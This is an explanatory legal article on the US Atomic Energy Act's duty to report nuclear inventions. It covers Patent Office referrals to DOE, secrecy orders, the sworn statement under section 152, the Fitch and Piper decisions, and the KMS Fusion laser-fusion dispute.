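Section 151 has no penalty of its own, but section 223 of the Act (42 U.S.C. 2273) makes it a crime to willfully violate any provision of the Act for which Congress has not specified another criminal penalty. The maximum is a $5,000 fine, two years in prison, or both, although general federal sentencing law now allows larger fines for offenses this serious. If the offender intended to injure the United States or to secure an advantage for a foreign nation, the maximum rises to a $20,000 fine and twenty years in prison.

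The word "willfully" makes the crime much narrower than the duty. In criminal law, it usually means that the accused knew the conduct was unlawful. The engineer who should have recognized the use of her seal in February, but did not, may have missed her deadline without committing a crime. Someone who understood the use but had never heard of section 151 probably would not have committed a crime either.

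To convict, prosecutors would have to show that the accused made the invention, knew what it was useful for, knew of the duty and deliberately let the 180 days pass without filing either a report or a patent application. Internal company emails could prove all of this. Without such documents, an inventor could plausibly claim not to have known the law or the invention's use. Newman and Miller worried in 1947 that inventors would claim not to know the use, and the 1961 wording still allows that defense to a criminal charge.

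Section 151 also gives DOE no lesser sanction, such as a fee for late reports. The Act still requires anyone who applies for an award to have complied with section 151(c), a link between reporting and awards that Congress made in 1946. But a company that intends to profit from a secret process loses little by giving up the chance of an award.

### How many people report?

It is unclear how many reports inventors have filed since 1946, or whether the Justice Department has ever prosecuted anyone for failing to file one. When the AEC asked Congress for a longer deadline in 1961, its explanation did not mention how many inventors were reporting or how many were late, though both numbers would have been relevant.

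Without a count of reports, it is hard to judge how well the duty works. A small number might mean that most inventors apply for patents instead, as Congress expected, or that few people outside the nuclear industry know the duty exists. The number of patent applications that reach DOE would help to distinguish these explanations, but it would not reveal inventors who keep their processes secret.

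An absence of prosecutions would be just as ambiguous, and even a complete list of court cases would show little about how many people ignore the duty. The willfulness requirement protects inventors who do not know the law, and the government cannot prosecute someone over an invention it has never heard of.

Section 151 does not require DOE to publish annual totals of reports, but subsection (e) should not prevent it from doing so, because a total would reveal nothing about any one inventor. If DOE published totals for civilian and weapon-related inventions alongside the number of patent referrals, readers could see whether the separate report brings the government anything that the patent system does not.

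## How the Patent Office passes applications to the Department of Energy

An inventor who applies for a patent in time does not have to report separately to the Department of Energy, because Congress expected the Patent Office to tell the department about the application. Suppose the engineer with the vacuum seal files her application on June 1, 2027, almost three months before her deadline. She has met her duty, and whether the department learns of the seal now depends on how the Patent Office's staff interpret her description.

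### A rule broader than the statute

Section 151(d) requires the director of the Patent Office to notify DOE of every application that, in the director's opinion, discloses an invention reportable under section 151(c), and to give DOE access to it. The director does not have to be certain, and the section gives applicants no right to object. The text printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* applies this duty to applications "heretofore or hereafter filed", so in 1954 the duty also covered applications already pending at the Patent Office.

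The regulation that carries out this duty, 37 CFR 1.14(d), is broader. It covers applications that "appear to disclose, purport to disclose or do disclose" an invention relating to atomic energy, whether or not the invention would be useful in producing or using anything. The regulation appears in the USPTO's manual for examiners.

The word "purport" matters because nobody at the Patent Office has checked whether an invention works when the application arrives. If an applicant claims to fuse hydrogen in a jar of water at room temperature, an examiner may eventually reject the claim as unbelievable, but that could take a year or more. If the Patent Office had to settle the question before notifying DOE, its staff would be judging nuclear physics that DOE understands better, and DOE would learn late about a strange process that did work. Under the rule, the Patent Office passes on the claim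 as the applicant makes it, so DOE has to read some worthless applications.

Because the threshold is so low, the rule also provides that a referral is not a determination that the subject matter is useful, is an invention, or falls within section 151. If the Patent Office refers the engineer's application, she cannot present the referral to investors as official confirmation that her seal would work in an enrichment plant, and DOE cannot treat it as proof that she had a duty to report.

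### Two minutes per application

The Licensing and Review unit handles security matters at the Patent Office. Under *Secrecy, Access, National Security, and Foreign Filing*, a chapter of the USPTO's examining manual, designated staff screen every application on receipt for material that might affect national security if disclosed. They also look for inventions in which DOE or NASA might own rights, which leads to the request for a sworn statement.

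The search for ownership leaves out provisional applications. These are cheaper filings that hold a filing date for up to a year, and the Patent Office never examines or publishes them. Staff still screen them for security, and neither section 151(d) nor the regulation exempts them from referral. But an inventor who files a provisional application and then drops it might well satisfy the reporting duty in section 151(c) with a document that received only the security check.

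The screeners use lists for that check. According to the USPTO's *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office* (1991), the main one was the Patent Security Category Review List, supplied by the defense agencies, and staff also used export control lists. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that campaigns against excessive secrecy, obtained the 1971 edition of the Review List through a freedom of information request. Nestor (2026) notes in the law review article *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that this edition includes inflatable boats and solar generators alongside chemical weapons, and that the government has since released only heavily redacted editions. Nestor complains that private inventors therefore have little warning of what might attract a secrecy order.

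Inventors in the nuclear field are somewhat better off because a published regulation gives the test for sending applications to DOE. But they still cannot tell how screeners apply "relating to atomic energy" to a pump, a seal or an alloy.

Screeners spend little more than two minutes on each application, according to a union motion reported in IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). In October 2025 the patent examiners' union asked a federal court to block an executive order that had ended its bargaining rights on national security grounds. Its motion stated that just 25 of nearly 9,000 examiners screen applications, and that they do so as an ancillary duty. The union had a reason to choose low figures, because it wanted to show that security work is a minor part of the office's business. Even so, its figures suggest a heavier load than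 "ancillary" implies. At two minutes each, the 600,000 applications it counts per year would take 20,000 hours. That is 800 hours per screener, or around two-fifths of a full-time job.

A reviewer can recognize a reactor or a centrifuge in two minutes, but may miss the nuclear use of the engineer's seal, particularly if her application describes it as a part for vacuum chambers in semiconductor factories. Section 151(c) excuses her from reporting the seal if her application describes it, even if the application doesn't mention the nuclear use that made it reportable. She could therefore comply with the law without DOE learning of the seal.

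Examiners can catch what the screeners miss. The USPTO tells all of them to watch for "obviously sensitive subject matter", including material added by amendment, and to alert the screening staff. Examiners spend much longer on an application than screeners do, but they may still not flag a civilian vacuum seal, because it is not obviously sensitive.

### Who at DOE may read the application

The Patent Office sends applications to DOE under two statutes. Under section 151(d), it must refer an application because of its subject, even if publication would be harmless. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, it must show an application to DOE, the Defense Department and other designated agencies if the Commissioner for Patents believes that publishing it might harm national security. An improved fuel rod for a commercial reactor would normally go to DOE only under section 151(d), while a new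 way of enriching uranium would probably go under both statutes.

Neither statute names an office or rank within DOE. The Secrecy Act, as published by WIPO (the United Nations agency for intellectual property), requires everyone who sees an application to sign a dated acknowledgment, which goes into the file. Section 151(d) has no such requirement. These signatures would help an applicant who later suspected that someone at DOE had disclosed the idea, although DOE must keep the application confidential in either case.

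The Secrecy Act allows DOE to delegate its powers, so a relatively junior official could request a secrecy order, but the Secretary or Deputy Secretary must decide whether to classify private work. The government can therefore stop a private applicant from disclosing an invention even if neither of them has decided whether it is classified.

### Release, a sworn statement or secrecy

Most patent applications pass the security screen without further review. If DOE has no concerns about an application it sees, the Patent Office clears it and examines it in the ordinary way. The Patent Office cannot grant a patent until the security review is complete, and neither section 151 nor the Secrecy Act sets a deadline for DOE to finish.

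While a review continues, the Patent Office holds back publication until six months after filing or three months after it referred the application to a defense agency, whichever is later. This does not delay publication of the engineer's application. If the screeners refer it on July 1, the hold lasts until December 1, 2027, a year before the Patent Office would normally publish it. The hold matters more for someone who filed a provisional application a year before the full one. The eighteen months before publication run from the earlier date, so publication could come as little as six months after the full application, and a referral made more than three months after the full application would delay it.

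If DOE might own rights in an invention, the Patent Office asks the applicant for the sworn statement about how the invention was made, even if the invention raises no security concern.

The Atomic Energy Act gives DOE a right to read atomic energy applications, but DOE must use the Invention Secrecy Act to keep an invention secret. The USPTO noted in 1991 that DOE had to recommend an order under the Secrecy Act to block a patent's publication. Congress passed that law in 1951 to continue the wartime system of secrecy orders in peacetime. Nestor explains that the United States was about to sign a peace treaty with Japan, which would have ended the existing orders and released the inventions they covered.

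### How a secrecy order works

The Secrecy Act sets a higher standard for private inventions than for the government's own. If the government has a property interest in the invention, the agency concerned needs only to believe that disclosure "might" harm national security. For a private invention, the Commissioner must first think that it might, and then DOE or a defense agency must conclude that it "would". The Commissioner must then issue a secrecy order. The Defense Technology Security Administration (DTSA) coordinates the military's reviews. According to DTSA's *Patent Security Reviews*, a recommendation from one reviewing agency is enough for an order.

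The Patent Office issues three types of secrecy order. Type I covers unclassified technology under export control, and Type II covers classified material held by companies with a Defense Department security agreement. According to the USPTO's *Secrecy Orders*, agencies outside the Defense Department, such as DOE, use Type III. This type is the strictest for a private inventor because it forbids disclosure to anyone without the Commissioner's written consent, which the Commissioner can give only if the requesting agency agrees. Type III orders often come with a permit that relaxes these limits.

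If DOE decides that the engineer's seal solves a problem in enrichment centrifuges and requests a secrecy order, she receives a letter forbidding her to disclose the seal to anyone who did not already know about it, including her own employees. The order covers the seal as well as the application, so she cannot publish an article about it either.

If she has already explained the seal to an American colleague in the United States, she must promptly tell him about the order and the penalties for breaking it. If she has shown it to a supplier in Germany, she must not mention the order to him, but must send the Patent Office his name and address, the date, and an account of what he learned. The government then learns how far knowledge of the invention has spread, information that a report under section 151(c) need not include.

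The Patent Office takes her application out of its electronic image system and continues to examine it on paper. If the seal qualifies for a patent, the office notifies her and suspends the case until the order ends. She can petition the Commissioner to cancel the order, for example because someone has already published the same design, and can appeal a refusal to the Secretary of Commerce within sixty days. She can also ask DOE which passages are sensitive and offer to delete them, provided the rest still explains how to make the seal.

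The USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimates that the office will receive five petitions a year to cancel secrecy orders and twenty to modify them or permit disclosure. The office forwards each petition to the agency responsible for the order, which makes the decision. Five is very few, given that more than six thousand orders are in force. Private inventors may still be unhappy with their orders, since most orders cover inventions by government employees or contractors, who have less to gain from publication. Nestor also points out that applicants may not know why the government selected their invention, which makes an order hard to contest.

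A secrecy order lasts up to one year, and the Commissioner must renew it each year if the agency determines that the national interest still requires secrecy. The Act lets orders run longer without renewal during a war or a national emergency declared by the President. Even after an order ends, an inventor whose application contains Restricted Data must keep protecting that data until the authorities say they have declassified it. For nuclear inventions, the order may therefore add to an existing duty of secrecy.

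Anyone who knows of a secrecy order and willfully discloses the invention can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to two years, or both. The Commissioner can also treat the invention as abandoned, in which case the applicant loses any claim against the government based on it. Willfulness should be easier to prove here than under section 151(c), because the inventor has received a letter explaining what the law forbids.

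An applicant whose patent the government withholds can claim compensation from the agency that requested the order, for the damage and for any government use of the invention. If the two sides cannot settle, the agency can pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the applicant can sue for the rest. According to Nestor, a House committee in 1980 called this right "more illusory than real".

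### How many orders there are

The Patent Office reports its totals by fiscal year, which ends on September 30. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* collects them and shows which agencies asked for each year's new orders.

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New orders | Requested by DOE | Imposed on private inventors | Canceled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 6 | 21 | 8 |
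| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 4 | 29 | 0 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 7 | 25 | 27 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 1 | 0 | 40 |

DOE requested 23 of the 674 new orders in these five years, or about 3 percent. The sharp rise in 2024 came almost entirely from the armed services and other parts of the Defense Department. The IPWatchdog report gives the union's estimate of about fifty orders a year, which fits 2020 and 2021 but is far below the 2024 total.

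The Federation's table divides only new orders by agency, so DOE's share of the 6,471 orders in force is unknown. The table also doesn't show how many of DOE's 23 orders applied to private inventors. Some probably covered work by DOE's own contractors, who run most of its laboratories.

*National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, a web article dated 2024 that must have been updated since, lists 102 new secrecy orders, 30 canceled and 6,543 in force for fiscal 2025. It names no official source, but adding the new orders to the 2024 total and subtracting the canceled ones gives exactly 6,543. *Your patent sucks*, the transcript of a video about patents, gives the same total and lists 18 orders on private inventors. Neither source breaks down the new orders by agency.

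These figures count orders, which result from only some referrals. DOE may have read hundreds of applications, or many thousands, for each order it requested. One would expect few orders from a rule that covers civilian reactor parts and doubtful fusion devices as well as enrichment processes. The number may also be small because the government has released so much nuclear information.

### Inventions the screeners never see

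The Patent Office never sees an enrichment process that a company keeps as a trade secret, or a discovery that an inventor publishes without seeking a patent. American law also lets inventors publish up to a year before they apply, and some do. Nestor argues that the America Invents Act, which took effect in 2013, weakened the secrecy system by extending this allowance, particularly for disclosures abroad. But American inventors already had a year to file after publishing, so the change probably made an existing weakness somewhat worse. Many other countries do not offer this allowance, so inventors who want foreign patents have a reason to file before they publish.

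Inventors might also avoid the screeners by applying only in another country. To prevent this, the Secrecy Act requires anyone seeking a foreign patent on an invention made in the United States to get a license from the Commissioner or wait six months after applying at home. This gives the government time to find sensitive inventions before a foreign patent office receives them. An American application counts as a request for the license, so most applicants do not have to do anything else. If an invention is under a secrecy order, the applicant cannot get a license without the consent of the agency that requested the order.

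Someone who wants to apply for a patent abroad before applying in the US must petition for a license and provide the material they plan to file. The USPTO expects 6,948 such petitions a year from people with no corresponding American application, and its staff screen the material. The office therefore sees thousands of inventions that it might otherwise miss. However, a petition is not a patent application, so section 151(d) does not clearly require the office to notify DOE of it, and an inventor who applies only abroad must still report the invention to DOE.

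An inventor who applies abroad without a license can lose the right to an American patent. This deters a company that wants to sell in the United States, but not someone who never wanted an American patent. That person faces the same criminal penalty as someone who discloses an invention under a secrecy order, and it also applies only to willful violations. The USPTO expects another 144 petitions a year from people who have already applied abroad by mistake and want a retroactive license. That figure excludes people who never notice or never admit the mistake.

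Inventions made outside the United States need no license. Patent Office regulations keep US applications for these inventions from defense agencies, and DOE counts as a defense agency under the Secrecy Act. But Section 151(d) makes no exception for foreign inventions and, as a statute, should override the regulations. So DOE is probably entitled to read, for example, a German company's US application for a new enrichment process.

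### Referral compared with the inventor's report

The referral works even if the applicant has never heard of section 151, because the inventor files for commercial reasons and an official decides whether to notify DOE. The invention report, by contrast, depends on the inventor's initiative.

When the inventor cooperates, reporting has advantages over screening patent applications. The engineer knows from her customer that enrichment plants need her seal, while a screener must infer this from a description that may not mention nuclear plants. Only reporting covers unpatentable discoveries and trade secrets, although companies may be reluctant to report their secrets.

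An inventor has 180 days to report to DOE, but patent law allows someone who has kept an invention private to wait much longer before filing. If a company applies for a patent on a process it has run privately for years, DOE may learn from the referral that the company should have reported it long before. This would still be hard to prove, because neither a patent application nor a report has to state when the company recognized the nuclear use.

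## The sworn statement required of patent applicants

Section 152 of the Atomic Energy Act requires an applicant for a patent on a nuclear invention to state under oath where the inventor did the work, who paid for it and whether the government had a part in it. Patent applications explain how an invention works but do not otherwise have to include these facts. The Patent Office may not grant the patent without the sworn statement unless DOE has already settled its own rights in the invention.

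DOE uses the statement mainly to find out whether it owns the invention. Under section 152, nuclear inventions that come out of DOE contracts belong to the government unless DOE waives its claim. Congress adopted this policy partly because it feared that the few companies with access to secret work would monopolize the field. Applicants who have never dealt with DOE must also file the statement. They can say that no DOE contract was involved, but in doing so they usually disclose who employed them and whose laboratory they used, which an invention report need not include.

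The U.S. Code requires the applicant to give "the full facts surrounding the making or conception" of the invention and say whether it arose under any contract, subcontract or "arrangement" with DOE or for DOE's benefit. This applies even if DOE spent no money. A company that tested a device in a DOE laboratory at its own expense, under an agreement to share the results, should therefore mention the agreement.

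A government license does not count as an arrangement of this kind, according to an opinion by the AEC's general counsel preserved in the NRC's *Interpretation of section 152 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*. If an engineer at a licensed power station improves a coolant pump, the license alone gives the government no claim to the improvement.

Companies that work for DOE normally also have to disclose their inventions under their contracts. Suppliers to Oak Ridge National Laboratory agree to assign inventions to the government under a patent clause, *Exhibit 1B* (2021). For these inventions, the sworn statement should mostly confirm what DOE already knows. DOE learns more from the statements of people it does not pay.

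### What the applicant declares

The USPTO's *Content of the Statements* (2013), a page in its examining manual, advises applicants to include facts unique to the invention and warns that a printed form with only broad, general assertions will not normally be enough. However, the page's model declaration for inventors who had no government money consists largely of such assertions.

Employed inventors declare that they conceived and made the invention while working for the company they name, that it relates to their job, and that they made it in working hours with the company's facilities, materials, funds and information. Self-employed inventors declare that they worked on their own time and used only their own resources. Both also declare that the invention did not come from a contract with the AEC, ERDA or DOE, and acknowledge that willful false statements are punishable.

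Each version has a line for "other relevant facts", for anything particular to the invention. Suppose the engineer with the vacuum seal is self-employed, and a customer gave her an enrichment plant's specifications while she was designing the seal. She could not honestly declare that she had used only her own information. She would have to change the wording and describe what the customer gave her, and DOE would then know that someone was passing on the plant's specifications.

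The model statement has no space for the date of the invention or the day the inventor recognized its nuclear use. An applicant who follows it can therefore satisfy the Patent Office without revealing that a report under section 151(c) was overdue. "Full facts" ought to include at least the date of the invention, because ownership can depend on whether a contract was in force at the time.

The inventors normally sign, because nobody else is likely to know as much about how they made the invention. The manual also allows a company that owns the invention, or has a sufficient interest in it, to sign. But according to a note beside the model declaration, all the inventors should sign, so a cautious company would collect every inventor's signature. If the Patent Office later adds an inventor to the application, that person must file a supplementary statement.

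An inventor may not know how the employer paid for the work. A researcher at a large company could work on a project for a year without learning that the accounts department had charged it to a DOE subcontract. In that case, the inventor can repeat what the company told them and name the source, or the company can add a declaration from someone who knows. The company may also make the statement for an inventor who has died, lost legal capacity, disappeared or refused to cooperate, but not just because scheduling is difficult.

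### The procedure and its deadlines

An applicant can file the statement with the application. If the applicant does not, and the security screeners have marked the application as of interest to DOE, the USPTO sends an informal letter shortly after filing. The letter sets no formal deadline, but a reply within 45 days speeds up the case. If the reply is defective, the Licensing and Review unit writes again to explain what is wrong.

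If the applicant does not answer or does not cooperate in correcting the statement, the Patent Office formally requests a proper one. The applicant then has thirty days to provide it. The manual allows no extension, although applicants can buy more time to answer most other letters from the Patent Office. If no proper statement arrives, the office treats the application as abandoned.

The applicant can ask the office to revive the application. The manual cites In re Rutan, a 1986 decision of the Commissioner of Patents, on this point. Under the general rule on revival, the applicant must pay a fee, state that the delay was unintentional and supply the missing reply, so an applicant who still wants the patent has to give the government the sworn statement.

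The table follows the engineer's application, filed on June 1, 2027, assuming that she takes the maximum time at each stage and that DOE claims her patent.

| Step | Time allowed | Engineer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Patent Office sends the informal letter | Shortly after filing | August 2, 2027 |
| Applicant replies | 45 days suggested | September 16, 2027 |
| Patent Office makes the formal request | None set | October 4, 2027 |
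| Applicant files the statement | 30 days, no extension | November 3, 2027 |
| Patent Office sends DOE the statement and application | Once the application is otherwise ready for approval | DOE receives them on March 1, 2029 |
| DOE claims the patent | 90 days from receipt | May 30, 2029 |
| Applicant requests a hearing | 30 days from notice of the claim | June 29, 2029, if she has notice on May 30 |

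DOE may wait a long time for the statement, because section 152 requires the Patent Office to forward it only when the application is otherwise ready for approval. In the example, that is sixteen months after the engineer signs. If the examiner permanently rejects her claims, the office never has to forward the statement. NASA has a similar right to sworn statements about space inventions, but the Patent Office must send it copies "forthwith".

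DOE can read the application itself much sooner, under section 151(d), and may see the statement in the file. Because no patent exists yet, the delay matters less for deciding who owns one than it would if DOE relied on section 152 to learn where sensitive work was happening.

The Patent Office doesn't ask for statements on provisional applications, so an inventor who files one and then drops it never has to explain under oath how the invention came about.

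If DOE does nothing within its ninety days, the Patent Office can grant the patent to the applicant. If DOE claims the patent, an applicant who still says the invention did not come from a DOE contract can take the dispute to the office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a panel of judges. According to the USPTO's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration or Department of Energy* (2017), the Board generally follows the practices it uses for interferences between rival inventors. Either side can appeal to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals nationwide.

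### If the statement is false

An applicant who hides a government contract can lose the patent even after DOE has cleared it. Under section 152, DOE's clearance does not waive its rights if the sworn statement later turns out to contain a material falsehood, and DOE can have the patent transferred to itself in the Patent Office's records. The section sets no time limit for this. The transfer must follow the rest of section 152, so DOE would presumably still have to show that the invention came from one of its contracts, and a lie about something else would not be enough by itself.

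DOE sometimes settles its rights with a contractor before the Patent Office asks for a statement. That settlement is final unless the applicant made false material statements or failed to disclose material facts.

The model declaration also refers to section 1001 of the federal criminal code, which makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a false material statement to the government, punishable by up to five years in prison. The maximum for an ordinary failure to report an invention is two years. A false declaration would also be easier to prosecute than a failure to report, because the applicant has signed a document that describes the offense.

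Section 152 is effective mainly because the applicant wants a patent. An inventor who ignores the request for a sworn statement gets no patent, and the government doesn't have to find or prosecute anyone. This also limits the section's reach, since a company that keeps its process secret never applies for a patent and so never receives the request.

### Proving a link with a government contract

Even when the statement is truthful, people can dispute whether a contract covered the invention. Chief Judge Markey (1974) dealt with such a dispute in *Patent Appeal No. 9124*, usually called Fitch v. Atomic Energy Commission. Researchers at the chemical company W. R. Grace had invented tiny spheres of uranium oxide for nuclear fuel, and the AEC claimed the patent.

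Grace had worked on such spheres under a subcontract that ended in June 1961. A new AEC contract that began in November did not cover them. The evidence indicated that the idea for the invention dated from December 1961 or later. The researchers had used some material left over from the subcontract, and the company's records partly mixed AEC work with its own.

The Patent Office's board gave the patent to the AEC because Grace had not proved that its work was separate. The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, which then heard these appeals, reversed and held that the AEC had to prove the connection. The court considered the expired subcontract and the AEC's continuing interest in the spheres irrelevant. It also held that having the idea while another contract was running was not enough.

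Markey gave the statute's two phrases separate meanings. An invention arises "in the course of" a contract if someone makes or conceives it in performing the required work, or as a result of that work. It arises "under" a contract if someone makes or conceives it while the contract is running, and the contract specifically provides for it, at least in part. The physicist Keith Brueckner's dispute with the AEC over laser fusion raised the same question of what an inventor owed to government work.

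Since the government must prove the link, it depends heavily on what applicants disclose. An applicant in Grace's position could honestly swear that the invention did not arise in the course of a contract or under one. But the model declaration also has applicants deny that the invention was made "in connection with" a contract. Congress removed similar language from section 152 in 1961 because it was unclear and possibly too sweeping. Grace's researchers would have had trouble signing that denial, given the leftover material. An applicant with such a history would do better to describe it than to sign the standard sentence, and DOE would then learn more than it needs to decide ownership.

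Disputes continued after DOE took over from the AEC. In Department of Energy v. White (1981), Judge Rich considered both sides' appeals of the board's ruling on a DOE claim. The next year, Judge Baldwin wrote an opinion in an appeal brought after the board refused to let the Secretary of Energy take a patent on Milton Szulinski's application. DOE therefore could not count on the board to accept its claims.

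### Piper and the meaning of "useful in"

Nobody disputed the facts in the sworn statement in *Piper v. Atomic Energy Commission*, the most important case for the reporting duty. Miller (1974) wrote the court's main opinion, later in the same year as the Fitch decision. James Piper and his colleagues at Southern Research Institute had made drugs to protect the body against radiation. They injected mice with the drugs and exposed them to lethal doses of X-rays or gamma rays. No untreated mouse survived thirty days, but some of the treated ones did, in proportions that varied with the drug and the dose.

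In their application, filed in December 1968, the inventors suggested giving the drugs to patients during X-ray therapy. They added that the drugs might protect people at the edge of a nuclear explosion or travelers in space. The Patent Office asked for a sworn statement, and the inventors declared that they had done the work under an Army medical contract. Neither side disputed that the contract was for the AEC's benefit, but the inventors' lawyers argued that section 152 did not apply because the drugs were not "useful in the production or utilization of special nuclear material or atomic energy".

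The AEC claimed the patent, and the board agreed. The board reasoned that the drugs were useful in nuclear work because they could protect the people doing it, which made them "proximately related" to production. In its brief, the AEC suggested that workers making, refining or separating plutonium might take the drugs instead of relying on shielding, or in addition to it.

The court reversed the decision. Miller found the phrase "by no means clear" and thought it absurd that a broad enough reading would cover the nuts and bolts on general-purpose machinery. He chose the narrower reading because Congress had wanted in 1954 to widen the field for private patents. He also reasoned that the drugs had no "essential or fundamental relationship" to producing or using nuclear material. The AEC's own lawyer had admitted that atomic energy is produced the same way whether or not people nearby have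 taken the drug.

Miller agreed with the AEC that section 152 is not limited to inventions useful solely in nuclear work, so the ruling does not exempt an invention merely because it also has civilian uses. The drugs fell outside the section because they were too far removed from the nuclear process.

In his Piper concurrence, Markey agreed with the result but would have ruled only on these drugs. He reasoned that they act on the effects of radiation in living bodies and play no part in producing or using anything nuclear. He also thought the AEC's argument would cover almost any invention, since one can imagine circumstances in which the lack of it would hinder nuclear work. The AEC's lawyer had conceded that a tranquilizer would not qualify, even if nervous workers could not do their jobs without it. Markey left open the possibility that later inventions could qualify if they directly affect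 the process without being part of it.

Rich dissented. He argued that the President's call for wider private patents concerned which inventions anyone could patent, a question Congress dealt with in section 151. Section 152 was new in 1954 and settled only who owned inventions made under contract. He also thought a protective device could be useful in an activity without changing it, as a raincoat is useful in the rain. A reactor runs the same way without its containment vessel, the heavy structure that holds in radiation after an accident. By his colleagues' reasoning, shielding and containment might fall outside the Act too.

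Rich also pointed out in his dissent that the same phrase appears in the Act's other patent provisions. For example, he said an inventor of better shielding might now be unable to claim an award. Section 151(c), which sets out the duty to report, also contains the phrase. If it means the same thing there, the inventor of a radiation drug does not have to report it, and the inventor of a better radiation suit or shield may not have to either.

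There are good arguments for giving it the same meaning. Courts usually assume that Congress uses a phrase consistently within one chapter of a law. They also tend to resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favor of the accused, and willfully failing to report is a crime. But Miller's main reason doesn't apply to the reporting duty. An inventor who files a report keeps the right to a patent, so a broad reading of section 151(c) would not limit what private inventors can patent. A court could therefore read the same words more broadly when the government wants only information. The Federal Circuit treats its predecessor's decisions as binding, but an appeal in a prosecution for failing to report would go to a different court, which could disagree.

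Piper probably makes little difference to the inventions that mattered most to Congress. A new enrichment process, a fuel rod or a method of recovering plutonium is part of production or utilization under any of the judges' views. The engineer's seal is harder to classify. If it is an ordinary seal that happens to fit an enrichment machine, it resembles Miller's nuts and bolts. If it lets the machine hold a better vacuum and so separate isotopes more efficiently, it affects production directly. She would be wise to report it, but if she decided in good faith that Piper excused her, prosecutors would struggle to show that she willfully broke the law.

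The narrow reading could still exclude inventions the government would want to know about. A drug that let people work beside unshielded plutonium would be valuable to a secret weapons program that could not build proper shielding. If the drug's inventor applied for a patent, DOE would probably hear of it through a referral. Piper's team had to file their statement before any court decided whether section 152 covered their drugs. If the inventor kept the drug secret, DOE would have to rely on the inventor to report it, and after the Piper decision the inventor would have a reasonable argument that no report was required.

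## KMS Fusion: a private company enters a classified field

In 1969 Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, told the AEC that he had worked out how to release fusion energy with lasers. He had consulted for many of the AEC's laboratories and now also worked part time for KMS Industries, a private company that hoped to build reactors. The AEC ordered him to stop, classified his patent applications and questioned whether he owned the inventions they described. By 1971 it had let the company continue, under government security rules and at the company's expense.

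### Brueckner's background

Laser fusion uses intense beams of light to compress and heat a tiny pellet of hydrogen fuel until the atomic nuclei join. A hydrogen bomb also compresses its fuel, so the AEC treated much of laser fusion as weapons information, although it had declassified its general research on fusion reactors in 1958.

Brueckner had learned about both subjects through government work. *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008) records that Brueckner consulted at Los Alamos in 1953, soon after the first hydrogen bomb test, and knew how the bomb compressed its fuel. In 1963 he organized a summer study of high-powered lasers for the Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon. The study was among the first places where scientists discussed laser fusion, according to *Keith Brueckner (1924–2014). A biographical memoir* by Bialek (2023), a physicist and Brueckner's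 son-in-law.

The AEC sent Brueckner to a fusion conference in the Soviet Union in 1968, where he heard about foreign experiments in heating fuel with lasers. Back home, he and his colleagues modeled a fuel pellet on a computer. He told Wellerstein that they had expected the laser to heat the pellet and were surprised when the model showed it imploding. Wellerstein asked him more than once how a calculation about heating could have produced that result by accident.

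It is unclear which agency paid for the calculations. According to Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015), which reports a lecture by Wellerstein, the AEC was not interested in Brueckner's ideas and he got the money from the Defense Department. Brueckner, however, recalled an AEC grant in 2008. The American Institute of Physics' archive entry for *Documents relating to the KMS Fusion Project, Inc., 1971-1984* supports the Defense Department account, because it lists an early history of the project's contract with the Pentagon's Defense Atomic Support Agency. The source of the money affects whether the AEC had a claim to the invention under section 152.

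Brueckner told Wellerstein that he could not take the classified contract to his university. Brueckner was already consulting for KMS, whose head, the physicist and entrepreneur Keeve Siegel, agreed to back the work.

### How the AEC found out

Brueckner told the AEC about his results himself, in October 1969 according to Scienceline. By his own account, he went to the agency's headquarters and described them to the Director of Classification, who advised him to apply for patents to protect his position.

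Brueckner filed nine applications in November, according to a news item that ran beside *DuBridge Discusses Science Budget, Support and Organization* in the August 1970 issue of Physics Today. The AEC promptly classified them as Secret-Restricted Data. Its security staff also ordered him to stop work in 1969, but it is unclear whether the order came before or after he filed. The AEC acted on what Brueckner had told it if the order came first, but officials may have read the full descriptions in the applications before deciding if it came later.

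When Brueckner and Siegel persisted, officials threatened Brueckner with jail for allegedly possessing nuclear weapons technology, according to Scienceline. Siegel leaked information to reporters and complained that the government was trying to silence his company. Almost forty years later, Brueckner remembered the AEC as strict but reasonable, though Wellerstein says the letters from the time give a different impression.

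### The terms on which KMS continued

The AEC soon relaxed its order enough for theoretical calculations to continue, although Brueckner could not discuss the technical content openly. In February 1970 KMS representatives met the AEC's commissioners and proposed a research program under the agency's security regulations, funded by several commercial organizations. In August the AEC's general counsel, Joseph Hennessy, told Physics Today that a technical review was nearly complete. The agency was considering whether it could separate the idea's possible weapons uses from the reactor concept.

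Brueckner credited the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, with finally deciding to let the company proceed. Bialek writes that KMS obtained a no-cost contract after much negotiation and continued its work under it from 1971. The government paid nothing, but the company could legally do classified work. Wellerstein found signs in Brueckner's papers that everyone on the project had to be an American citizen who had not worked on earlier military laser projects. Brueckner did not remember those conditions.

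The contract created a new risk for KMS. Section 152 applied even to a contract without payment, so the AEC could have claimed whatever KMS invented under the contract unless the agency waived its rights. Brueckner's 1969 inventions came before the contract, so any claim to them had to rest on his earlier government work.

KMS set up a subsidiary, KMS Fusion, in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in 1971. Siegel and outside investors, including Burmah Oil, funded it. Brueckner took leave from his university to become KMS Fusion's technical director and built a staff of about forty scientists.

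### Did the patent applications take the place of a report?

Brueckner's fusion method was reportable under section 151(c), but his patent applications almost certainly took the place of a report. His conversation with the Director of Classification would not have been enough, because he had to file a complete description.

An application filed on November 30, 1969 would have met the 180-day deadline if June 3 or later was when Brueckner first had reason to believe his invention had a nuclear use. That fits Scienceline's account, in which he thought he had the answer in October. The AEC could have argued that his earlier computer results gave him reason to believe this sooner, but its known complaints were about secrecy and ownership. It is unclear whether he also sent a separate report. He did not mention one to Wellerstein, and section 151(e) would have required the AEC to keep it confidential.

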